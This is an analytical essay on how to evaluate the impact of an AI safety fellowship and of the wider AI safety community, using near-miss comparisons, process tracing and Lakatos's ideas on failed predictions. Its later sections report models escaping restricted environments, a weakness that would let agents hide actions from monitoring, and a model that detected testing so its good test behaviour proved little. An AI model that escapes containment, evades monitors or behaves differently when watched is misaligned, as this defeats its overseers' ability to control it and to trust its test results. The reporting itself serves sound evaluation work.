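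Admission by lottery removes the bias. If 200 applicants are good enough for the fellowship's 100 places, the evaluator can draw 100 names at random and follow all 200 applicants. The directors may dislike this because they would have to turn away some of their favourites, and mentors who choose their own fellows may refuse. A compromise is to admit the best 80 outright and draw the last 20 from the next 40. But that compares only 20 people with 20, so the estimate would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. The directors would need to pool results from ten classes to reduce it to about 10 points.

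A regression discontinuity design admits applicants by a cut-off score instead of a lottery. Applicants just above and below the cut-off should be almost equally promising, so a sudden jump there in the share who later work in safety is probably the effect of admission. This takes the directors little extra work if they already score applicants, but they can't make exceptions for people they like. Only applicants near the cut-off provide much information, and the result applies only to them. It would help a donor decide whether to pay for more places, but it could miss most of the fellowship's value if that comes from a few outstanding fellows.

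The cut-off also has to affect who gets in. MATS used a score to let about 600 applicants through to the final stage for summer 2026, but mentors almost never ranked the people at the bottom of that group, so an applicant just above the line had hardly more chance of a place than one just below it. The waiting list is more promising. Comparing the 63 or so people on it with the 120 who received offers would give a margin of error of about 15 points. *MATS fellow selection* lists no comparison of this kind among its main findings, although MATS has the records to begin one. Kidd has said that independent analysis by a capable team would be better than analysis by a programme or its funders.

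The cheapest method is to ask applicants, before they learn whether they got in, how likely they are to hold a safety job in two years if the fellowship rejects them. Applicants may exaggerate their commitment to impress the selectors, so the evaluator should keep the answers secret from the directors. The evaluator can later check the near misses' answers against what happened. If their estimates averaged 40% and 40% of them held safety jobs two years later, there is some reason to trust the fellows' estimates too.

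### What the fellowship's results show

The directors of the invented fellowship originally claimed that it makes the difference for 50 of every 100 fellows. Suppose that, before any results arrive, they accept that this was too optimistic and lower the claim to 20. They also pay the evaluator to follow 100 near misses from each class instead of 50.

Two years after the first class ends, 48% of fellows and 40% of near misses have safety jobs. The gap is 8 percentage points, and its margin of error is

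1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100) = 0.137

or about 14 points. The 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true gap 95% of the time, therefore runs from about −6 to 22. The directors can point out that it includes the 20 they claimed. A skeptic can point out that it includes zero, and that it even includes a fellowship that makes people less likely to enter the field.

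The table shows how the interval narrows if later classes have the same percentages.

| Classes pooled | People in each group | 95% interval for the gap | Cost of the fellowship by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | −6 to 22 points | $5 million |
| 3 | 300 | 0 to 16 points | $15 million |
| 8 | 800 | 3 to 13 points | $40 million |

With three classes, the interval excludes 20 points, so the directors' claim is very probably too high. Zero is right at the edge of the interval, so it is less clear whether the fellowship has any effect. If the true gap is 8 points, an interval based on three classes has only about an even chance of excluding zero.

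The pooled gap of 8 points is also below the 15 points the directors predicted, but above the 5 points at which they agreed to stop. If the fellowship makes the difference for 8 fellows in 100, and the later links are as strong as the directors believe, each class produces about 0.3 fellows who change a decision. The cost per such fellow would be about $17 million, compared with the original estimate of $2.8 million.

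These intervals account only for chance. Suppose that, before admission decisions, fellows had put their chance of getting a safety job without the fellowship at 45% on average, and near misses had put theirs at 40%. If both groups were right on average, selection explains 5 of the 8 points and the fellowship's effect is only 3 points.

People who can't be traced add more uncertainty. If the evaluator finds every fellow but only 90 of every 100 near misses, and 36 of those 90 have safety jobs, the observed share is still 40%. The gap would shrink to 2 points if all ten missing people had safety jobs and grow to 12 if none did. With a 46% response rate, like that of the 2024 MATS survey, the range would be far wider.

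Even a perfect lottery would not show whether the fellowship increased the number of people working in the field. In his 2023 post for MATS, Kidd discusses the concern that training programmes produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs. Suppose 100 fellows and a comparison group of 100 near misses compete for 88 safety jobs. Without the fellowship, 44 people in each group would get one, but with it, 48 fellows and 40 near misses do. The gap matches the observed 8 points, yet the field has gained no one, because each extra fellow took a job that a near miss would have had.

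Kidd replied that some alumni start organisations that hire other people. He has argued elsewhere that AI safety organisations struggle to grow even when they have money, which suggests that good candidates are scarcer than jobs. If he is right, fellows mostly fill posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. The evaluator can check this by asking each employer, soon after it hires a fellow, who it would have hired instead, or whether it would have left the post empty.

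## Reading the record of what the AI safety community has caused

An evaluator can compare the careers of a hundred fellows with those of a hundred near misses, but this doesn't work for the last link in the invented fellowship's chain, where a fellow changes a decision about building or releasing an AI system. The directors expect fewer than two fellows from each class to do this, and nobody can rerun a decision without the fellow. To find out whether she made the difference, the evaluator has to use what political scientists call process tracing, which means studying who wanted what, the order of events, and what people wrote down at the time.

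### Hoop tests and smoking-gun tests

Suppose, in the invented example, that an AI company postpones a release by three months. A former fellow who works there believes her objection caused the delay, while a skeptical colleague thinks the model was simply behind schedule.

A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. If the fellow caused the delay, she must have objected before the company decided on it. Finding that she first objected a week later would almost rule out the claim. An objection made in time proves little, though, because employees often object to things without any effect.

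A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, such as a private memo in which the chief executive tells the board, before announcing the delay, that her objection persuaded him. Few chief executives write such memos, so the lack of one weakens her claim only slightly.

The table gives invented probabilities for each result, and the confidence of someone who began at 50%.

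| Result | Probability if she caused the delay | Probability if she didn't | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She objected before the decision | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% |
| She objected only afterwards | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 9% |
| The evaluator finds the memo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 94% |
| The evaluator finds no memo | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 42% |

The names therefore label different patterns of likelihood ratios. An essay in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* notes that the tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, which also underlies the ratios. According to BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, a single piece of evidence seldom both confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Both explanations may also be partly true. The model could have been late, and the fellow's objection could have made it easier for her managers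 to admit it.

### The charge that the community helped to start the AI companies

The most serious charge of backfire against the AI safety community is that it helped create the companies it now worries about. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that people inspired others to build superintelligent AI by warning that it was possible and immensely powerful.

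For DeepMind, Landau-Taylor points to money. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute (now called MIRI) and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the community, was also an early investor. For OpenAI, Landau-Taylor points to ideas and a conference. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a meeting held by the Future of Life Institute, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, citing safety concerns. They soon received $500 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive was the second-largest donor in effective altruism.

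On these facts, the charge passes a hoop test, because it would be hard to sustain if the founders had never met anyone from the community. But contact alone is weak evidence. Few people took human-level AI seriously in 2010, so anyone who wanted to build it would probably have met the people who wanted to make it safe. Progress in machine learning could also have caused both the conference and OpenAI.

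Testimony from a founder comes closer to a smoking gun. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was there for the second event, but he was writing more than seven years later, and the remark would embarrass Yudkowsky, a prominent critic. Altman gave a reason closer to the time in a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through a lawsuit. He wrote that he thought nobody could stop AI from being developed, and that it would be good for someone other than Google, DeepMind's owner, to get there first. The email is good evidence that concern about AI and rivalry with Google both played a part, but it doesn't show how much of the concern came from the AI safety community.

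Landau-Taylor recalls asking two of the community's leaders in 2013 whether raising awareness might inspire people to speed up AI, and says both thought it entirely plausible. These conversations are more relevant to whether the leaders could have foreseen the harm than to whether they caused it. A commenter on LessWrong points out that Landau-Taylor had long belonged to the wider rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, so he was not a complete outsider.

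### The charge that safety researchers sped up the technology

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, focuses on what safety researchers did once the companies existed. *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026) gives most detail about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models as a step towards supervising more capable systems. According to Ngo, their work led to ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

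Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if it had learned only from examples of good dialogue. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. Another researcher objected that the smaller model had an advantage because it had learned to please those same raters, and Ngo accepts that this is plausible. But he also quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had expected the method to fail and later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis's change of mind is fairly strong evidence that the method mattered.

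It is harder to tell whether the researchers mattered, because someone else might have developed the method soon afterwards. Ngo writes that their work differed little from what a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done. He means this as a criticism, but it also suggests that such a person would have done the work eventually, in which case the safety researchers brought the method forward by perhaps a year or two.

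Ngo points out that the people most likely to have done the work instead were other safety-minded researchers, who were also telling themselves that someone else would do it. Suppose that any one of five such researchers would have developed the method if the other four had not. Removing one of them changes nothing, but removing all five could delay the method by years. A person deciding whether to take a job may therefore be right that she is replaceable, but a funder of the whole community can't make the same argument about the community.

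Ngo's evidence about DeepMind comes from a history by Sebastian Mallaby. The company had paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's early language models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI and urged his new colleagues to catch up. Mallaby writes that his arrival "tipped the balance". In 2020 Irving and a colleague began work on DeepMind's first large language model. Because Mallaby identifies a person, an argument and a change of direction, his account is much stronger evidence of influence than a shared conference. OpenAI also published its model GPT-3 that year, which DeepMind could hardly have ignored, so Irving may have sped the company up by months rather than years. If Mallaby is right, the episode supports part of the usual case for joining an AI company, that one safety-minded employee can change its course, although the new course may have been more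 dangerous.

Ngo also tests stated motives against later conduct. Some defended faster progress by arguing that it would reduce an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could later allow a sudden and dangerous jump in AI's abilities. Anyone who believed this should have been reluctant to increase the supply of chips. Ngo remembers hearing the argument from Altman in 2022 or 2023, and then learning that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Ngo concluded that the argument had never been sincere. Altman could instead have changed his mind, but the comparison is a useful hoop test for anyone's motives.

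Despite all this, Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. He thinks judging this would require reasoning about consequences on a scale he can't handle reliably. He is confident, however, that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend can't be trusted with great power. After seeing further evidence, he also withdrew part of his reconstruction, an accusation that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper.

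### Counting benefits by the same rule

One commenter on Bergal's case for capacity building argued that capacity building has probably had a strongly negative effect so far, if the founding of the three AI companies counts among its results.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was plausible but not obvious. In his view, anyone who blames the movement for all three companies has to credit it just as broadly. The movement has a long public record of worrying about these risks and is one of the few places people look for ideas about what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from acceleration.

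Bergal agreed. She also doubts that the acceleration was large enough to deprive society of much useful time, and suspects that a world without the movement would face the same risks with less understanding of them. She argues that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that new programmes will accelerate it much less than the early ones did. If she is right, even a disastrous record would not settle whether to fund the next class of fellows.

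The demand for consistency is fair. Christiano helped develop RLHF, which was used to train ChatGPT, and started the project that became METR, an organisation that measures dangerous abilities in AI systems. If involvement by someone from the community is enough, both ChatGPT and METR count. If only things that wouldn't have happened without the community count, either might be excluded. A critic could make the total negative by applying the looser rule to ChatGPT and the stricter one to METR, and a supporter could do the reverse.

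Consistency does not show whether the community has done more good or harm, though. Bergal offers an intuition about the counterfactual world, not a measurement. Ngo complains that defenders of the overhang argument can always construct a counterfactual worse than the present. The same objection applies to Bergal's reply and to critics who imagine a better counterfactual.

A researcher at Anthropic asked Ngo for a more careful count of the benefits. He pointed out, for example, that today's AI systems often write out their reasoning in language people can monitor, when that reasoning could have turned out less readable. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of them to luck. He declined to do the count because he thinks nobody can evaluate such counterfactuals reliably.

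The dispute depends on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the movement, and how much the lost time would have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the movement brought powerful AI forward by two years, while its other work cut the risk by 3 percentage points. The movement lowered the risk by 1 point overall if each lost year would have cut it by 1 point, but raised it by 1 point if each would have cut it by 2. The table lists evidence that would help settle the dispute.

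| Disagreement | Evidence that would favour the critics | Evidence that would favour Bergal and Habryka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the companies would have started anyway | Other investors turned DeepMind down before Thiel agreed, or OpenAI's founders had no plans before the conference | Other investors made offers, or the founders' plans predate their contact with the community |
| How much sooner useful chatbots arrived | No laboratory without safety researchers was close to a similar method | Such a laboratory already had a working prototype |
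| What people would have done with more time | Safety research and regulation advanced steadily while AI was weak | They advanced mainly after capable systems appeared |
| What the movement added | Companies with few ties to it protect the public equally well | Those companies have weaker safeguards, or copied them from companies with close ties |

An evaluator could start on the third row now, because the dates of laws, grants and papers are public. Evidence for the first two rows would have to come largely from private records and from witnesses who may still be willing to talk.

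A donor to the invented fellowship should also judge the community's activities separately. A commenter on Ngo's earlier essay, *What just happened*, distinguished MIRI's technical research, which had not made matters significantly worse, from Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI, which some writers thought had done so. She isn't responsible for either, but she should ask which one the fellowship resembles. Habryka's rough guide is whether a programme sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, or to places where their main job is to help others understand what is happening.

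### The employees' letter

The other claim to test against the record is that safety-minded people would make a difference at critical moments. In 2026, AI companies suffered serious security incidents, and many people inside them said publicly that progress might be too fast. If safety-minded people are ever going to make that difference, there should be some sign of it in a year like that.

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July 2026 that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed a letter to the US government. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI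 development". Asking for the ability to slow down later is a smaller commitment than calling for a slowdown, which is how some headlines described the letter.

The claim passes a hoop test, since people with ties to the community did sign. One was John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early paper in the field. But the timing suggests another cause. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as following a major security incident at OpenAI. Some signatories also gave reasons that have little to do with any movement. Dawn Song cited her own tests of how well AI agents find security flaws, and Stephanie Chan wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her. Perhaps anyone close enough to the technology would have worried by then.

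Two kinds of record would help to separate these explanations. If the organisers drafted the letter before the incident, the incident can't have given them the idea, although it may have brought in signatures. If alumni of safety programmes signed at the same rate as colleagues in similar jobs, the programmes probably made little difference to who signed. A higher rate among alumni would be some evidence that the programmes made a difference, though they also attract people who are already concerned.

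By late November there were small signs of progress towards what the signatories wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that OpenAI had published data on how quickly its models' basic training was improving and had proposed using such data as a pacing measure. Agreeing on a measure is a necessary step, but it doesn't by itself slow anything down.

The letter could also prove harmful. In early 2025 Landau-Taylor predicted that a US government convinced of AI's power would fund and organise its development, most likely through the military. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a related essay, lists persuading the US government to take powerful AI much more seriously among the strategies likely to repeat old mistakes. Both sides could agree now to check at the end of 2028 whether the government has mainly responded by restraining AI development or by joining it.

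### The training pauses

Pausing training is a bigger sacrifice for a company than letting its staff sign a letter. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped a restricted environment. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

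Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, and most companies will halt work after an accident whether or not they employ anyone who worries about catastrophe. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, and any of them might have had a complaint. If the probability of a pause after such an incident were 0.9 at a company where safety-minded staff have influence and 0.7 at one where they don't, a pause would raise someone's confidence that those staff have influence from 50% to only 56%.

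The incidents could explain the pause on their own, but Dafoe's theory also requires a crisis, because he expected decision-makers to turn to a prepared community during one. The useful evidence is therefore what the company did in response and who shaped that response. Ordinary caution would be a hard explanation to defend if a safety team proposed the pause over product managers' objections, or kept training stopped after engineers had finished the repairs. If lawyers proposed it and training resumed as soon as the repairs were done, the community probably contributed little.

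OpenAI's public account is consistent with a pause for repairs. During the September pause, the company used AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and then ended the pause. Safety staff could still have played a decisive role that the account leaves out, since companies seldom publish their internal arguments. The messages in which someone first suggested a pause would be far more informative, and a lawsuit may one day make them public, as one did with Altman's 2015 email.

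Amodei's public call to slow down is testimony from someone with the authority to act on it. In September he argued that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to understand and control it. But slowing down might hurt his company less than it appears. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) points out that most companies are far from making full use of the AI they already have. An industry-wide slowdown would also protect Anthropic from being overtaken, so his call would be stronger evidence if he had promised to slow down alone.

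### The outside investigations

The strongest evidence for the claim comes from METR and Redwood Research, the safety organisation that Coefficient Giving helped to start. OpenAI let both groups examine its systems. According to The Straits Times, they announced in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

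In this case, an evaluator can trace several consecutive steps: donors funded an organisation, its staff gained access to a leading company, they found a problem, and the company reported fixing it. An evaluator can't trace effects this far by counting jobs or signatures.

OpenAI might have found the same weaknesses without help, since its own testing turned up other unknown flaws a few months later. An ordinary security firm might also have found them. OpenAI could partly settle this by publishing which weaknesses it already knew about. The pilot review's start date also matters, because the July breach can't explain why OpenAI agreed to a review that began before it. Inviting outside critics without a crisis would be much more surprising.

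Even if these repairs happened only because of METR and Redwood, the effect on the risk of catastrophe is uncertain. Better monitoring might stop a disaster, or it might mainly give OpenAI the confidence to build something more dangerous.

### The dropped pledge and the continued releases

The best evidence against the claim comes from Anthropic, the leading AI company with the closest ties to the community. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

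A strong version of the claim is that safety-minded people will make their company keep a burdensome promise even when competitors are close behind. Anthropic's promise was a hoop test for this, because if such people couldn't protect a promise there, they would probably struggle elsewhere. Suppose the chance of Anthropic dropping the promise was 10% if the strong version is true and 50% if it is false. Someone who initially gave the strong version a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 17% after seeing Anthropic drop the promise.

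A weaker version is that safety-minded people will get their company to stop particular work when the danger is visible. The dropped pledge is only weak evidence against this version, and Anthropic's decision to halt some work in August is consistent with it.

Competition is the obvious cause of the change. *Pacing the Frontier* describes the same problem, with each company under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic's defenders could reasonably argue that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful companies, and that dropping a promise is more honest than planning to break it. But if they are right, influence within a single company is worth less than many people thought when they took jobs there. The invented fellowship's directors should lower the probability they assign to their fifth link, that a fellow's organisation will choose the safer option because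 of her.

Knowing who at Anthropic wrote the change would also help. If safety staff wrote it, they clearly have influence, but the case that their influence reduces risk is weaker. If they opposed it and lost, they have less influence than supporters hoped.

An OpenAI release bears even more directly on the fifth link. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes how safety researchers tested Astra, OpenAI's new model. Around half the time, the model detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. The researchers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. They had reached the right position, but the company did not choose the safer option.

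Rodriguez hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI safety and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little the testers achieved. But she was arguing that companies can't restrain themselves without outside rules, and the story suits that argument. She does credit OpenAI with pausing its biggest training run before the release. A fair test would therefore include whether the testers changed the release, such as its date or safeguards, as well as whether they stopped it.

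Continued development in general is weaker evidence. Mowshowitz reported in late November that OpenAI had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Skeptics and most supporters would have given further releases about the same high probability, so these would count heavily only against anyone who had predicted that safety-minded staff would halt development.

### One history, chosen in hindsight

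Process tracing can make an explanation of one event much more or less credible, but it doesn't let anyone observe a 2026 in which the AI safety community never existed. An evaluator who proves that METR found a particular weakness still has to guess what other people would have done with METR's money and staff.

People also tend to pick cases after they know how events turned out. Suppose that AI companies make ten important safety decisions in a year, and that each has an independent 20% chance of looking like a success for the community even if the community has no effect. The chance of at least two apparent successes is then 62%. A supporter who writes about those two and leaves out the other eight will sound convincing, and so will a critic who does the same with apparent failures. The evaluator can reduce this problem by listing every case of a certain kind, such as every major release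 and every serious security incident at the leading companies in 2026, and then applying the same tests to each.

Most of the testimony also comes from people with something at stake. METR and Redwood report their own findings, companies explain their own pauses, and funders describe the achievements of groups they pay for. These accounts have the same limits as the career surveys. Ngo is a partial exception because he criticises his own past conduct, but he also has a new research programme to promote. Documents from the time are usually better evidence than memories, especially when the writer did not expect outsiders to read them.

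The record is also biased towards people who did something. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one researcher recalled that at a retreat in early 2023, his group had talked about ways to make language models more capable. The group didn't publish the ideas or work on them, and it later had trouble attracting funding and keeping staff. He pointed out that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. Ngo gives Anthropic some credit for not releasing its chatbot before ChatGPT, but smaller acts of restraint mostly leave no trace. If there were many of them, the community did more good than the record shows.

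Researchers could make future restraint easier to check. Someone who decides not to publish a dangerous idea could write it down and post a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. If another group later published the idea, she could release the document, and anyone could confirm she had written it first. She would have to describe the idea in enough detail to show that it would have worked, which may take more time than most people will spend on something they have decided not to do.

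## What philosophers of science allow after a failed prediction

The directors of the invented fellowship predicted that fellows would beat near misses by at least 15 percentage points, but the evaluator found a gap of 8. The directors could conclude that the fellowship achieves less than they thought, or they could say that the gap narrowed because many near misses had joined a rival programme. The second explanation might be correct, or it might be an excuse. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how to tell the difference, mostly using examples from physics and astronomy.

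### Risky predictions

Karl Popper compared Einstein's theory of gravity with the psychological theories that were popular in his youth. Einstein had calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend starlight by up to 1.75 arcseconds, about one two-thousandth of a degree. The Sun's glare normally hides the stars whose light passes close to it, as *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015) explains, so astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse on 29 May 1919 to test this. Their measurements were close to Einstein's figure. Popper was impressed because anyone who did not already believe Einstein would have expected a different result, which would have refuted the theory.

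Alfred Adler's theory, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, was not at risk of refutation. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of Adler could say the first man needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Because the theory fits either act, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and neither act is evidence for the theory.

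Popper concluded that people who propose a theory should say beforehand what would make them abandon it. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, summarises Popper's idea of intellectual honesty as "specifying precisely the conditions under which one is willing to give one's position up". A stopping rule applies the same idea to a project.

### What a failed prediction refutes

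In 1906, the French physicist Pierre Duhem described a difficulty with rejecting a theory because its prediction failed. Every prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as the theory, so a failure shows only that at least one of these premises is false, not which one. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended this argument.

Lakatos imagines that astronomers at Jodrell Bank, a British observatory, use radio waves to track objects circling a distant star. The positions they record contradict the best theory of gravity, but they calculated those positions using a theory about radio waves, so they could blame that theory instead. He writes, "we propose a maze of theories, and Nature may shout INCONSISTENT".

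A researcher whose prediction fails can conclude that her procedure was invalid or that her theory was wrong. The psychologists Greenwald and Ronis call this choice the "disconfirmation dilemma" in *On the Conceptual Disconfirmation of Theories* (1981).

Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, separates two versions of the Duhem–Quine problem. The weak version is that no experiment can refute a single assumption in isolation. The strong version is that there is no rational way to choose which assumption to change. He accepted the weak version and spent much of his career arguing against the strong one. Rubin (2025) notes that this approach requires conceding that theories about causes are not logically refutable. That concession applies to every theory of impact, because a theory of impact is a theory about causes.

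Sometimes an auxiliary assumption really is at fault. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine appeared to refute him, because its atomic weight is about 35.5. As Lakatos recounts, Jean Stas concluded in 1860 that Prout's idea had no foundation. But Stas and others had assumed that chemical methods could separate any two pure substances. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues found that atoms can differ in weight yet behave identically in chemical reactions. Ordinary chlorine contains roughly three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, which averages to 35.5. Prout's idea turned out to be roughly right, about a century after he proposed it.

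Prout's followers defended him by saying the chemists' samples were impure. They could have said this about any measurement, so the defence needed a limit.

### Judging a series of revisions

Lakatos proposed that we should judge how a series of theories changes over time instead of judging one theory at one moment. He called such a series a research programme. Its hard core is the set of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up. For Newton's followers, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The core is surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number of planets and how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, supporters revise an assumption in the belt and keep the core.

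A good programme also has what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a plan for improving the belt. Newton first worked out the motion of a single planet, treated as a point, around a fixed Sun. He then let the Sun move, added more planets, gave them a size, and finally included their pull on one another. He knew the early versions were false, and he knew roughly how he would replace them.

To show how supporters use the belt, Lakatos tells an imaginary story about a planet that strays slightly from its predicted path. A follower of Newton suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling it off course, calculates where this planet must be, and asks for a bigger telescope. When astronomers see nothing there, he suggests that a cloud of dust hides the planet, and asks for a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds no cloud, he may question its instruments, but he never doubts the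 law of gravitation.

Lakatos did not regard this as mere stubbornness, because other people can learn from each revision where to look for something new. He called a programme progressive if its revisions keep leading to new predictions, at least some of which come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared in 1758. Lakatos called a programme degenerating if its revisions only explain away what has already gone wrong.

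Lakatos's main example of degeneration was Marxism. He wrote that Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to occur in the most industrialised society and socialist countries to have no conflicts of interest. When the revolution occurred in Russia instead, and the Soviet Union and China later came into conflict, Marxists explained both events, but he thought their explanations predicted nothing new. Lakatos was not a neutral judge, since Hungary's communist government had imprisoned him in the 1950s, but a reader who disagrees with him about Marxism can still check whether a theory's explanations of its failures predict anything new.

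### Three kinds of ad hoc revision

Lakatos distinguished three kinds of ad hoc revision. The table illustrates them with things the fellowship's directors might say after missing their prediction.

| Kind | What is wrong with it | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | It makes no new prediction | "The real benefit was never about jobs" |
| Unsuccessful | It makes new predictions, but none comes true | "The gap will be 15 points if we leave out near misses who joined a rival programme." The evaluator leaves them out, and the gap is still 8 |
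| Patched | Some new predictions come true, but the changes don't follow from any common idea | The directors blame a hiring freeze one year, a poor mentor the next and new visa rules the year after |

An empty revision is the most serious of these faults, because it makes the claim safer without adding a new way to test it. The directors did nothing wrong by proposing a revision that failed, since they told the evaluator exactly what to check and she learned something by checking it. They would be at fault if they kept using the explanation afterwards.

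The weakest reason to reject a claim is that it has been patched. Lakatos's example is the formula for heat radiation that Max Planck devised in 1900 to fit new measurements. Planck disliked the formula because it seemed arbitrary, but it was correct, and within a few weeks his attempts to explain it had led to the beginnings of quantum theory.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Two attempts by the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier to rescue Newton's theory show how hard it can be to judge a revision when someone first proposes it.

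By the 1840s Uranus was clearly straying from the path that astronomers had calculated. Le Verrier kept Newton's law and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of every large planet. He worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off that path. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin with a telescope and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. Planets stay close to a single circle around the sky, so even if an unknown planet existed, a random guess along that circle would have come within a degree of it only about once in 180 attempts.

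Mercury's orbit posed a similar problem. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts gradually, and in 1859 Le Verrier reported that it was shifting by 38 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. He again suggested an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, this time between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor then told him he had seen a dark dot cross the Sun that spring. Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan.

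Astronomers watched the Sun on the dates when Vulcan should have crossed it again, and saw nothing. During an eclipse in 1878, two experienced observers reported unknown objects near the Sun, but their positions disagreed and other observers could not find them. Photographs of later eclipses showed no planet either. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity explained Mercury's extra motion, by then measured at about 43 arcseconds a century, without a planet.

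The same astronomer used the same method in both cases, and each time he gave others something to look for. Nobody could have known from reading his 1859 proposal that it would be one of the unsuccessful revisions, and astronomers found out only by searching.

Astronomers also did not have to abandon Newton's theory as soon as they failed to find Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. Lakatos argues that the orbit may have refuted the theory, but that scientists had reason to reject it only once Einstein had offered a better one. Until then, it made sense to give up the planet and keep the law of gravitation, which still worked almost everywhere else.

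### How long may a supporter persist?

Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, thought that this scheme ruled nothing out. An astronomer who still believed in Vulcan in 1900 could say that the next eclipse would reveal it. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to enter a long period of success, as Prout's eventually did. Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards were only "verbal ornaments" unless he set a time limit.

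Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. A scientist may rationally continue a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided she does not deny its poor public record. He wrote that playing a risky game can be rational, but "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He added that journals should reject such scientists' papers and foundations should refuse them money.

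This reply is good enough for someone who risks only her own time. The open record also constrains the directors. If they have to publish each revised claim beside the prediction it replaced, readers can see whether the claim is getting weaker.

Lakatos's reply is not enough for a funder, because he told foundations to stop paying for degenerating programmes without saying how long a programme must degenerate first. Feyerabend's objection therefore applies to the funding decision too. Stopping at the first bad sign would have meant abandoning Prout's followers fifty years too early, but a foundation that waited for certainty would never stop. Lakatos conceded that such decisions require common sense and may be controversial.

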